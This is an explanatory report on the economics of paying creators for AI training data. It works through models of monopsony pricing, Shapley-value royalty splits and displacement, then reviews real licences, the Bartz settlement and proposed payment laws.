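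Suppose each hour an illustrator works adds $100 to the developer's revenue. The illustrator's time becomes more valuable as the day fills up, so after h hours, further work costs the illustrator $10 × h an hour. Together they would gain most from 10 hours, when further work costs as much as it adds. But the illustrator works only until that cost reaches the hourly pay, so the developer would have to pay $100 an hour to get 10 hours, and would keep nothing. At $60 an hour it gets 6 hours and keeps 6 × $40 = $240. At $50 it gets 5 hours and keeps 5 × $50 = $250, the most it can earn. The illustrator therefore works half as many hours as would be best for both together.

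This is monopsony power, a dominant buyer's ability to push the price it pays below the competitive level. Copyright gives the illustrator the right to refuse, but refusing $50 an hour means earning nothing from training. Competition between developers would weaken this power, especially because several of them can license the same drawing.

Free training leads to an even worse outcome in this model, because creators then do no work. That result is too extreme to apply directly to most creators, since Dai and colleagues leave out what people earn from readers, viewers and clients, so their creators' only income is from training payments.

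### The originality penalty

Dai and colleagues find that original creators fall furthest short of the amount of work that would be best for society. They call this the originality penalty. It occurs even though the developer might be expected to treat original creators best, since nobody else can supply what they make.

To get a little more work, the developer has to pay a higher rate for every hour, including the hours it could have bought at the lower rate. In the example, it therefore acts as if further work cost $20 × h an hour instead of $10 × h.

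For an illustrator whose work resembles nobody else's, each hour stays worth $100. The best amount is 10 hours, where 10h = 100, but the developer stops at half that, 5 hours, where 20h = 100.

When a large group of illustrators all draw much the same thing, further work loses value quickly as the group produces more. In the limiting case that Dai and colleagues study, the value of further work falls in proportion to 1/h², where h is the amount of work. The best amount solves 10h = k/h², where k is a constant, so h³ = k/10. The developer solves 20h = k/h², so h³ = k/20. The developer's h is still about 79% of the best amount, because the cube root of one half is 0.79. The developer gains little by cutting back on this group's work, since it needs the first few drawings and has little use for more.

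Original creators can still earn a higher rate. If the best amount of work for a typical member of the group is 2 hours, the developer buys about 1.6 hours at $16 an hour, while it pays the original illustrator $50 an hour. But the original illustrator works 5 hours less than the best amount, compared with 0.4 hours less for the typical member. Original creators may also have better-paid alternatives, so some may refuse to supply the developer.

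The economic model defines originality narrowly. It treats each work as an attempt at the best answer to a user's question, and any trend that creators share as only making that answer worse. This definition suits articles about medicine better than romance novels, whose readers may want a familiar ending.

### The curse of precision

Dai and colleagues also consider what happens over time if creators use AI in their own work. A better AI model is more tempting to rely on, so ordinary creators' works become more alike, and training on each new one improves the AI less. The developer then pays less for new works, and original creators may leave. The researchers call this the curse of precision, because a good model can cause its own stagnation.

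The price stays low because the developer pays everyone the same rate. Suppose an original work is worth $100 for training, an ordinary one is worth almost nothing, and one work in ten is original. The average work is worth about $10, so the developer won't pay more than that. Raising the rate would attract original creators, but Dai and colleagues assume it would attract ordinary creators faster, because AI helps ordinary creators produce more.

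If every original creator leaves, the AI's quality has a ceiling, however many ordinary works the developer buys. In the simplest version of the formula, the ceiling K solves K × (1 + λK) = 1, where λ measures how strongly a better AI makes ordinary works resemble one another. The ceiling is 1 when λ = 0 and falls to 0.5 when λ = 2.

Dai and colleagues accept that original creators would not have to leave if the developer could pay them more than the others. They assume it cannot, because originality is hard to check when a developer buys works in bulk. The originality penalty depends on the opposite assumption, that the developer knows how original each creator is and sets individual rates. The curse also depends on assuming that the developer considers only immediate profit, and that the AI's quality depends only on the human works the developer buys. Under that last assumption, better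 training methods and more computing power cannot improve the AI.

### Bargaining as a group

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that negotiates for all creators together, much like ASCAP and BMI, the American societies that license songs on behalf of many songwriters. Those societies mainly save the cost of separate negotiations, but the intermediary would also counter the developer's power as a buyer. A developer would lose little if one author withheld their books, so creators would have more leverage if the intermediary could withhold everyone's.

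The contract has two parts, an hourly rate and a fixed sum. In the illustrator's case, the rate would be $100, enough for the illustrator to work the full 10 hours. At that rate alone, the developer would pay $1,000 for work worth $1,000 and would have no reason to take part. The illustrator would therefore pay the developer a fixed sum, which would let the developer gain from the contract without changing the illustrator's reward for another hour of work.

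Ten hours cost the illustrator $500, so the work creates a gain of $500 to share. If the intermediary and the developer are equally strong, have no running costs and would earn nothing without a deal, each side gets $250. The developer pays $100 an hour less a fixed discount of $250, or $750 in all:

| | Developer sets the price | Intermediary bargains |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 5 | 10 |
| Developer pays | $250 | $750 |
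| Developer's gain | $250 | $250 |
| Illustrator's gain after costs | $125 | $250 |

The developer earns as much as before here, because it gets twice the work. A stronger intermediary would leave it with less.

The intermediary can do this only if it knows what each creator's work adds to the AI, what the work costs to make, and what everyone could earn elsewhere. Dai and colleagues assume full information and present the result as a benchmark rather than a finished policy. Creators would have reason to exaggerate their costs and originality, and the proposal does not yet include a way to check their claims.

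It is also unclear whether creators would join voluntarily. A developer could offer some authors slightly more to sell separately, which would leave the intermediary with fewer works to withhold. Requiring authors by law to join would prevent this but take away their right to refuse. In the United States, sellers who agreed to bargain together would probably also need an exemption from antitrust law.

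The price of training data may become harder to set over time. A collecting society can base the fee for an existing novel on what readers have paid for it. If AI developers become the main buyers of new writing, there will be no separate market on which to base the fee.

### Dividing royalties by contribution

An intermediary that collects one payment for many creators has to divide it among them. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose dividing it by contribution in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. A creator's Shapley value is what they add when they join the group, averaged over every order in which the creators could have joined.

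Suppose two illustrators, A and B, let a developer train a model on their drawings. The developer earns $60 more by adding A's drawings to a training set of public-domain pictures, $40 more by adding B's instead, and $80 more by adding both. The gain from both is less than $100, the sum of the separate gains, because the two sets of drawings partly overlap.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
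|---|---|---|
| A, then B | $60 | $20 |
| B, then A | $40 | $40 |
| Average | $50 | $30 |

A simpler method pays each illustrator what the developer would lose by leaving out only that person's work. A would get $80 − $40 = $40 and B would get $80 − $60 = $20, so $20 would remain undistributed. The method greatly underpays both people when their works are nearly the same. If each illustrator's work alone would add $60 and both together $62, it pays them $2 each, although the developer would lose $62 by leaving out both. The Shapley value gives each of them $31.

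Wang and colleagues suggest also counting the developer's own contribution, by treating the developer as another member of the group without whom nobody earns anything. With A and B in the first example, the developer would then keep about $43 of the $80, A would get about $23 and B about $13. These shares follow from the rule, but Wang and colleagues expect the developer would usually decide in practice how much to pass on.

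### The difficulty of measuring contribution

Nobody knows how much revenue a model would have brought in if it had been trained on different drawings, so Wang and colleagues measure each creator's contribution by probability instead. They compare how likely the model is to generate a given picture with and without that creator's work in its training data, and divide the payment for the picture accordingly.

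Wang and colleagues tested this on paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, training models on different combinations of the four. When a picture imitated one of the painters, that painter's share was the largest. They ran a similar test with the logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, and then asked for logos of Coca-Cola and DHL, which none of the four owners had supplied. The shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable, since no owner had a special connection with the result. But it also means the owners split the whole royalty even when they have contributed very little to the picture.

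The exact calculation needs a separate model for every combination of creators. There are 4 combinations for two creators, counting the one with neither, 1,024 for 10, and more than a million for 20. Wang and colleagues think the method would work best with a handful of large owners. The method could divide money among five publishers, but each publisher would still have to divide its share among thousands of authors.

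Creators could also manipulate it. If A in the first example supplied the same drawings under two names, A would receive about $53 in total instead of $50, at B's expense. Wang and colleagues assume that owners are honest and leave this problem to later research.

In *Computational Copyright*, a paper they have since revised, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used AI music to test some approximations that need less computation. Instead of retraining a model without a song, these methods use the trained model to estimate how its output would have changed. The estimates agreed reasonably well with the results of retraining. Wang and colleagues object that an earlier version of this approach, like the method of leaving out one creator at a time, neglects how works interact.

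Deng and colleagues also tested whether royalties could be based on how similar a generated song sounds to the songs in the training data, which would be much easier to explain to a musician. Similarity identified the few most influential songs but was a poor guide to the influence of the rest. A royalty based on it would leave out many musicians whose songs had helped the model in less obvious ways. In their simulations, the choice of formula also changed how concentrated musicians' income was, so a company that chooses the formula partly decides whether most of the money goes to a few stars.

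### How payment can increase displacement

Even a well-divided royalty can reduce a creator's ordinary sales. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) study a platform that sells creators' pictures and also runs an image generator trained on them, as the stock photography sites Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. They find that requiring the platform to pay creators for training data can lead it to sell fewer human-made pictures.

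In a simple example, two creators make pictures of quality 0.6 and 0.8. Buyers' tastes are spread evenly along a line of length 1, with the weaker creator at one end and the stronger at the other. Buyers value a human picture less the farther they are from its creator. For example, a buyer 0.1 away from the weaker creator values that creator's picture at 0.5. The generator matches every buyer's taste exactly. If it has no quality before training on the two creators' pictures, its quality after training is half the sum of theirs, or 0.7.

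The platform sets one price for all human pictures and another for AI pictures, and creators get half the revenue from their own pictures. Staying on the platform costs each creator 5% of their quality, or 0.03 for the weaker creator and 0.04 for the stronger. A creator who leaves takes their pictures out of the training data, which makes the generator worse.

The platform charges 0.70 for an AI picture whether or not it pays for training, because that is the most buyers will pay. If it does not have to pay for training, it keeps all 0.70 from an AI picture but only half the price of a human picture, so it would like everyone to use the generator. But the weaker creator would then earn nothing and leave. At a human price of P, the weaker creator sells to a share 0.6 − P of all buyers and earns 0.5 × P × (0.6 − P). The highest price at which these earnings still cover the creator's cost of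 0.03 is about 0.473, and the creator then sells to 12.7% of buyers.

Suppose the platform has to share half its AI revenue equally between creators who agree to training. The weaker creator's share more than covers the cost of staying, so the platform no longer needs that creator to make any sales. It keeps half of every sale, human or AI, so it chooses the price P that maximizes total revenue. At prices above 0.6, only the stronger creator can sell, to a share 0.8 − P of buyers, and the remaining buyers use AI. Total revenue is P × (0.8 − P) + 0.7 × (0.2 + P), which is highest at P = 0.75.

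| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a human picture | 0.35 | 0.473 | 0.75 |
| Buyers choosing the weaker creator | 25% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Buyers choosing the stronger creator | 45% | 32.7% | 5% |
| Buyers choosing AI | None | 54.6% | 95% |
| Weaker creator's income | 0.044 | 0.030 | 0.166 |
| Stronger creator's income | 0.079 | 0.077 | 0.185 |
| Platform's income | 0.123 | 0.490 | 0.351 |
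| Buyers' surplus | 0.133 | 0.061 | 0.001 |
| Total, less creators' costs | 0.308 | 0.589 | 0.634 |

Paying for training data drives the weaker creator out of the market for pictures but raises that creator's income more than fivefold. The stronger creator's income more than doubles. Buyers lose nearly all their surplus because human pictures become expensive and the platform charges buyers the full value of AI pictures. The platform also loses, so in this example it would pay creators only if the law required it. Total surplus across creators, buyers and the platform rises because more buyers get a picture that fits their taste exactly.

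The lost sales come entirely from the higher price of human pictures, because the generator is equally good and costs the same with and without payment. Both creators are better off and still supply their pictures, though someone who looked only at their sales would think they had been severely harmed. A photographer who wants people to choose their pictures might still see the drop in sales as a loss.

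If the generator improves by 0.1, the platform raises the AI price to 0.80. If creators are not paid for training data, the weaker creator still earns 0.03 and keeps the same buyers. If they are paid, AI serves the whole market and each creator earns 0.20 from training payments alone. The model by Luo and colleagues does not show whether such income would keep people making new pictures, because its creators cannot change the quality of their work.

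If the platform divides the royalty between the two creators in proportion to how much their pictures improve the generator, prices and sales stay the same, but the weaker creator's income falls from 0.166 to about 0.143 and the stronger one's rises to 0.209. A creator whose pictures add very little could then receive too small a share to stay, whereas an equal share would still cover the cost.

The lack of copyright in AI pictures could weaken the effect. Luo and colleagues do not consider ownership, but their formula for buyers who must spend effort writing prompts also fits buyers who would pay less for a picture without copyright. If the missing copyright makes every AI picture worth 0.1 less to its buyer, the AI price falls to 0.60 and the stronger creator's share of buyers doubles to 10%. The weaker creator still sells nothing and earns 0.135 from training, and starts selling again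 only if the missing copyright lowers that value by more than about 0.24, roughly a third of the original AI price.

The result depends on creators being able to take their pictures out of the training data, because the threat that they will leave is the reason to protect an unpaid creator's sales. That threat is plausible against a marketplace that needs new pictures or has to renew its licences, but much less so against a developer that has already copied millions of works from the internet and can keep using them.

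Luo and colleagues acknowledge that permanent rights would weaken the platform's reason to protect human sales. In the example, permanent rights would remove that reason. A platform that could keep the pictures without paying would earn 0.70 by selling AI pictures to everyone, compared with 0.490 if it had to keep the weaker creator. It would raise the price of human-made pictures to 0.80 or more, and both creators would sell nothing and receive nothing for training. A creator who grants permanent rights for a single fee also gives up the threat to take the pictures away, so the fee must also make up for the lost later sales.

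## Existing licences, settlements and proposed payment laws

Existing training licences differ in how long they last, which affects how much bargaining power creators keep. They also differ in who gets paid and what the developer may do with the works.

### News and book licences

In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins asked some of its authors to let a technology company, Microsoft according to press reports, train AI on selected older nonfiction books. The three-year licence paid $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher, and each author could refuse. The contract limited how much of a book's text the model could reproduce.

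An author who accepted would get $2,500, or about $833 a year. At the $4 a copy used in earlier examples, that makes up for about 208 lost sales a year. But refusing might not save those sales, because a model trained on other people's books about the same subject could compete just as well. An author deciding alone therefore has good reason to accept even a fee that would be too low if every author accepted it. The limit on reproducing text does not do much to protect sales, since a competing book need not copy any of the author's text.

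Amazon's multi-year agreement with the New York Times, announced in May 2025, lets Amazon train its models on the newspaper's articles and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as its voice assistant, Alexa. Turnpage's *Advisory Proposals* puts the deal at $20–25 million, an amount press reports described as annual. The Times had revenue of about $2.6 billion in 2024, so the licence adds less than 1% to that. The money goes to the Times, which owns what its staff journalists write.

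According to ProMarket, only the largest copyright owners, such as media conglomerates and scientific publishers, have the leverage and staff to negotiate such deals directly with AI companies, and independent journalists and artists are often left out. Terms also vary widely. Smith (2025), in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, finds nothing close to a standard licence and favours letting the two sides experiment.

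### What a licence fee measures

Amazon can gain from the articles that Alexa's answers draw on without owning the answers. Licence fees are direct evidence that some works are valuable to developers even if they don't own the output, but a fee can also pay for legal safety or access to new material.

Let V be the profit a developer would gain by training on a set of works, D the legal cost it expects if it trains on them without permission, and A the value of anything else the licence provides, such as today's news or clean digital files. If D is smaller than V, the developer would train anyway, and the licence saves it D. If D is larger, the developer would leave the works out, and the licence lets it gain V. The most it should pay is therefore

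A + the smaller of V and D

With V at $50 million, D at $10 million and A at $5 million, the developer would pay up to $15 million. If the courts then established that training needs no permission, D would drop to zero and the developer would pay at most $5 million, although the works would be as useful as before. A low fee can therefore reflect a weak legal claim even when the works are valuable to the developer.

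The reverse inference is safer. If the developer pays $12 million and A is $5 million, training on the works must be worth at least $7 million to the developer. It would pay for legal safety only if it wanted to use the works, because it could avoid the legal risk for free by leaving them out. This reasoning fails when a deal also settles claims over past copying, which the developer can no longer avoid by leaving the works out. Outsiders also rarely know A. It is probably large for a newspaper and small for an old book, so the HarperCollins fee is better evidence of the value of training than the New York Times fee.

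The option of scanning used copies also limits the price of licences for published books. According to Samuelson's keynote talk *Generative AI* (2025), Judge Alsup held in *Bartz* that Anthropic could lawfully buy used books and scan them. If other judges agree, a developer that can buy a used copy for $15 has little reason to pay thousands for a licence, unless the licence saves a great deal of scanning or the developer fears that a higher court will disagree.

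### The $1.5 billion Bartz settlement

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books that Alsup's fair use ruling did not cover. According to the United States District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, Anthropic downloaded the books from the Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror collections and must destroy those files, subject to legal duties to preserve evidence. Authors and publishers give up claims over past use of the listed books, including training, but keep any claims over what Claude generates. The settlement covers nothing after 25 August 2025, and the notice expressly rules out treating it as a licence to train.

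Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, describes the payment as a price on pirated text used to train Claude. But Anthropic stated in the settlement that neither of the pirated book collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If so, the payment reflects what a trial might have cost rather than what the books added to Claude.

Anthropic's settlement covers 482,460 works. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. At $750 a work, a common award in copyright cases, the total would have been about $362 million. A company that saw a 10% chance of losing, with an average award of $30,000 a work, would expect to pay $3,000 a work, which is about what Anthropic agreed to pay.

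The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), which the authors' lawyers filed on 2 September, gives these figures:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Works with a valid claim | 449,731 |
| First distribution, after fees and expenses | About $991 million |
| First payment per work | About $2,203.56 |
| Anthropic's last payment, still due | $450 million plus interest |

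After the lawyers' share, the last payment should add about $930 a work before interest, bringing the total to a little over $3,100. Anthropic had to pay it by September 2027, or sooner if a large funding event came first. Its stock market flotation in November was such an event, so the money is now due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the week of 23 November for the first payments, and Faisal reported on 28 November that authors were receiving them. Payments are delayed for books whose claimants disagree about the split. The appeals the lawyers listed in September concern only legal fees.

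Authors who own all the rights to a book keep the whole payment. For most other books, the author and publisher split it equally by default, which leaves the author about $1,570. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that the publisher Bloomsbury could receive about $21 million for its 14,087 titles. Many authors resent the split, although it follows a clause on copyright lawsuit money that is common in publishing contracts.

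The Anthropic settlement pays nothing for unregistered books. Anthropic downloaded about seven million books, but a book qualified only if someone had registered its US copyright within five years of publication, and either before the download or within three months of publication. One author quoted by Writer Beware lost payment on three books because the publisher had never registered them.

The settlement, though large, does not stop Claude from writing novels that compete with the authors' own, or Anthropic from buying the same books and scanning them.

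### Music companies and AI song generators

In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the song generators Suno and Udio for training on their recordings. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and licensed its music for a new subscription service that Udio would train on authorised recordings. Warner made a similar agreement with Suno a month later. None of the companies published the sums, so outsiders can't tell how much musicians will receive.

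The restrictions on users matter more for substitution. Under the Universal deal, Udio stopped users from downloading songs and kept the songs inside its service. Under the Warner deal, only paying Suno users can download songs, up to a monthly limit. Warner also said artists would decide whether their names, voices and compositions could be used in music generated by Suno users.

Streaming services usually divide a pool of money according to each song's share of plays. If the pool is $100 million and AI songs get 5% of the plays, human musicians lose $5 million. The legal scholars Parker and Goldenfein (2025) report in *Labor not property* that Udio was generating about ten music files a second, or six million a week. If those songs cannot leave Udio, they can't take a share of the streaming pool, though musicians can still lose income if people listen to Udio instead of a streaming service.

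A licence fee alone would not stop a company from flooding streaming services with generated songs, even if it paid the record companies $10 million. The download rule works whether or not anyone owns the songs, because it depends on control of the service. A user could still record a song from the loudspeaker and upload it elsewhere, and if nobody owned the song, copyright would not prevent other people from copying it.

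Parker and Goldenfein also describe deals that ElevenLabs, known for its voice generator, made for a music service. The deals were with Merlin, which works mainly with independent labels, and Kobalt, which represents songwriters and artists. ElevenLabs was not among the companies the labels had sued, so these deals are somewhat better evidence that licensed music is worth paying for. But it knew that Suno and Udio had been sued, and may have paid mostly to avoid a lawsuit itself.

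### Shutterstock's Contributor Fund

Shutterstock, a stock image company, licenses its collection to AI developers and shares the income with the photographers and illustrators whose work is included, through a Contributor Fund it set up in 2022. Contributors can opt out of future training. Each contributor's share depends on how much of their work is in the datasets that developers buy, not on how much that work improves a model.

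Paying by volume is cheap to administer because Shutterstock already knows who supplied each picture and where to send the money. But it favours people with large portfolios of similar pictures. A photographer with 5,000 pictures of office workers gets 100 times as much as one with 50 pictures of rare insects, even if a developer could do without most of the office pictures and has no other source for the insects.

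Bloomberg reported that Shutterstock earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023. If a fifth of that went to contributors and was split evenly across 500 million pictures, they would get about 4 cents per picture, and someone with 2,000 pictures would get about $83. The share and the number of pictures are assumptions, but even if contributors got all the money, they would get only about 21 cents per picture.

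Shutterstock's fund does not protect contributors' sales either. Luo and colleagues based the payment rule in their economic model on the fund, and in the model the payments make contributors better off even though they lose buyers. Shutterstock's contributors would be better off only if the payments exceeded their lost income from sales, and 4 cents a picture would not replace many sales.

### Samuelson's objections to collective licensing

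A collecting society could extend payment to creators who have no company such as Shutterstock or HarperCollins to negotiate for them. In a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Samuelson assessed whether such collective licensing could work for AI training. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to the journal's special feature, summarises the article's main conclusions: large publishers may negotiate licences successfully, but individual authors face prohibitive transaction costs, so collective licensing will not work without some intervention.

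Samuelson's 2025 talk describes several difficulties with licensing works for training. Models learn from material that people worldwide have posted online, often with no record of who owns it. Even for a book, the contract may not make clear whether the author or the publisher holds the right to license training. Outside music, the United States has few collecting societies with enough members. Antitrust law is another obstacle. A licence that every developer has to buy could also protect the largest AI companies, because they can afford it and new rivals may not be able to.

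*Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, a Hugh Stephens Blog post critical of Samuelson's position, lists a further question from an earlier article of hers, about whether developers would pay for a work once or each time they use it for training. At $20 per payment, a novelist whose book was used to train ten models would get $200 instead of $20 if developers paid for each model, but someone would have to keep track of what every model was trained on.

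Samuelson expects the costs would probably exceed the payments, as in the earlier example where it cost $60 to agree terms for a book worth $50 to the developer.

The cost can be much lower when existing collecting societies pay members they already know. Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* reports that Publishers' Licensing Services, which collects for British publishers and still lets them make their own deals, keeps a little over 5% of the money it handles. At that rate, a publisher owed $5 for each of 10,000 works would receive about $47,500. The objection is therefore much stronger for a hobbyist's blog than for a publisher's catalogue.

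Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, argue that collecting societies are uniquely equipped to license AI uses. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells such licences, published their paper. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, the centre, Sweden's music society STIM and Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency are among the bodies working on such licences, but the licences remain rare in the European Union. Even if societies are good at paying the owners they represent, they may cover only a small part of the material used to train models.

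In the talk, Samuelson accepts that creators who want to be paid have a point about fairness, since developers expect to earn billions from systems built on works they have generally not paid for.

### Payment laws under discussion

Governments could intervene in several ways:

| Scheme | Can creators refuse? | What developers pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU opt-out | Yes, by reserving their rights | Only what they agree in a licence | In force |
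| European Parliament's 2026 position | Yes, with a central body managing opt-outs | Negotiated fees, with more support for collective licences | A resolution, not law |
| UK | Yes, under existing law | Only what they agree in a licence | No replacement enacted |
| Indian committee's mandatory licence | No | A set share of revenue | A proposal |
| Senftleben's levy | No | A levy on AI services | An academic proposal |

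The law professor Martin Senftleben explains in *Win-Win* (2025) that copying works to train a model in the EU requires permission unless an exception applies. The main exception lets developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out by reserving the right. Owners who opt out can sell permission to train on their works, but creators who don't know about the opt-out give permission by default, and opting out can't remove a work from a model already trained on it.

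On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, for stronger rules on AI training. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Parliament wants developers to disclose fully what they train on. If a developer does not, courts would presume that it infringed copyright unless it proves otherwise. This would help creators who suspect that a developer used their work but cannot check. The Parliament also wants the EU's intellectual property office to manage opt-outs, and voluntary collective licences to be easier to arrange.

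Extended collective licensing would go further by letting a collecting society license the works of people who never joined, unless they objected. That would solve much of the coverage problem, but it fits poorly with the existing exception. As Wolters Kluwer explains, developers can already use works for free if the owners have not opted out, so the society could license only works whose owners have opted out. An author would have to opt out of free training to be paid, and then opt out again to refuse the society's licence.

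The UK government favoured an EU-style opt-out in its December 2024 consultation, but backed away from it in March 2026 after protests from creators. British creators have kept the right to refuse the use of their work in training, but have gained no new right to payment. The law firm K&L Gates, quoted on Kip Currier's ethics blog, advises developers to remain cautious about where they get training data.

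In December 2025, a committee appointed by the Indian government proposed letting developers train on any work they can lawfully access, with no right for creators to refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central organisation, which would pass it on to creators. A government-appointed body would set the rate. The technology industry association Nasscom dissented. The scheme would remove the need to negotiate with each author, but the money would still have to be divided among creators. A percentage of revenue would also raise little from a developer that gives its model away, as Meta does with Llama.

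Senftleben proposes a levy on AI output instead of a charge for training. Companies that offer generative AI would pay it to support human creators, and training would need no permission. A developer could not avoid the levy by training in another country. The levy could also compensate for losses that a training licence does not cover. In the earlier example, artists lost 32 picture sales a month to AI, but only 12 of those because of training on protected pictures. A training fee relates to the 12, while a levy could take all 32 into account.

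A levy can raise money even if nobody owns the output. A 5% levy on a $30 monthly subscription raises $1.50, whatever happens to the user's pictures. But a levy would hardly discourage substitution. The restaurant in the earlier example spends $15 on its menu drawing and saves $285. Even a 10% levy on the whole $15 would reduce that saving by only $1.50.

Samuelson's talk describes a levy that Congress put on digital audio recorders in 1992 to compensate for home copying. The computer industry got hard drives excluded, and people then copied music onto computers. A levy on AI subscriptions could similarly miss people who run free models on their own machines.

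*The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), a study prepared for the European Parliament, compares such policies in an economic model. It favours a statutory licence, in which the law permits training in return for a set fee, over licensing markets alone. Users bear most of the cost because developers pass it on. The statutory licence's advantage depends on the size of the fee, and the study also tests how far the fee can be from the best level before another policy does better. A government under pressure from both industries could easily set the fee too high or too low.

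### Who would end up with the money

A new right to payment may not benefit the people who make the works, because companies can require them to give it up as a condition of work. Doctorow argues that large games studios already behave as if training needed permission, and make voice actors grant it at the start of each recording session. Actors who object can leave, and the studio can train on the voices of those who agree and later hire fewer actors.

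Doctorow's historical example is sampling, the use of short extracts from older recordings in new songs. Early hip-hop artists sampled freely, and many of the older musicians they sampled were poor and justifiably angry. Paid licences became normal, but Doctorow says the fee, perhaps $500, comes out of the new artist's advance and usually goes to a label rather than the musician who made the original recording.

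Parker and Goldenfein add that paying for what a model learns from music could turn genre and style, which nobody owns, into the property of whoever holds the recordings. They also doubt that licence fees could replace lost royalties, since a company would have little reason to generate music if it cost as much as licensing human music. They report that most full-time musicians in Australia earn between $6,000 and $15,000 a year, about 15% of it from streaming. A musician at the top of that range would earn about $2,250 from streaming, and training fees worth a tenth of that would add about $225.

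One proposal would instead treat creative work as labour, with AI companies helping to fund a fixed basic income for artists, paid through a public body rather than through labels. Doctorow also prefers labour law, especially the right to bargain with all employers in an industry at once. Neither approach requires measuring what each song adds to a model, but a basic income for artists would require someone to decide who counts as an artist.

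The actual deals only partly support the objection. The New York Times receives all of Amazon's payment, and publishers get half of the *Bartz* settlement payment for many books. But HarperCollins had to ask each author for permission, and authors who had recovered their rights from a publisher keep the whole *Bartz* payment. Much depends on the contract and whether the author can afford to refuse it.

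The law can also give creators a payment that they cannot sign away. Under EU law, authors and performers who transfer their rental right to a producer keep an unwaivable right to fair payment. In the United States, half of the statutory royalties for digital radio go to performers through a collecting body, whatever their label contracts provide. Doctorow supports collective licences because creators can't bargain them away, so the objection applies only to rights that an individual can sell.

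A publisher may be able to recover even an unwaivable payment by offering the author a smaller advance. If both sides expect a new novel to earn its author $500 from training, a publisher with enough bargaining power can offer $9,500 instead of $10,000. It cannot reduce advances already agreed, so authors of existing books would be more likely to keep the money than authors of new ones.
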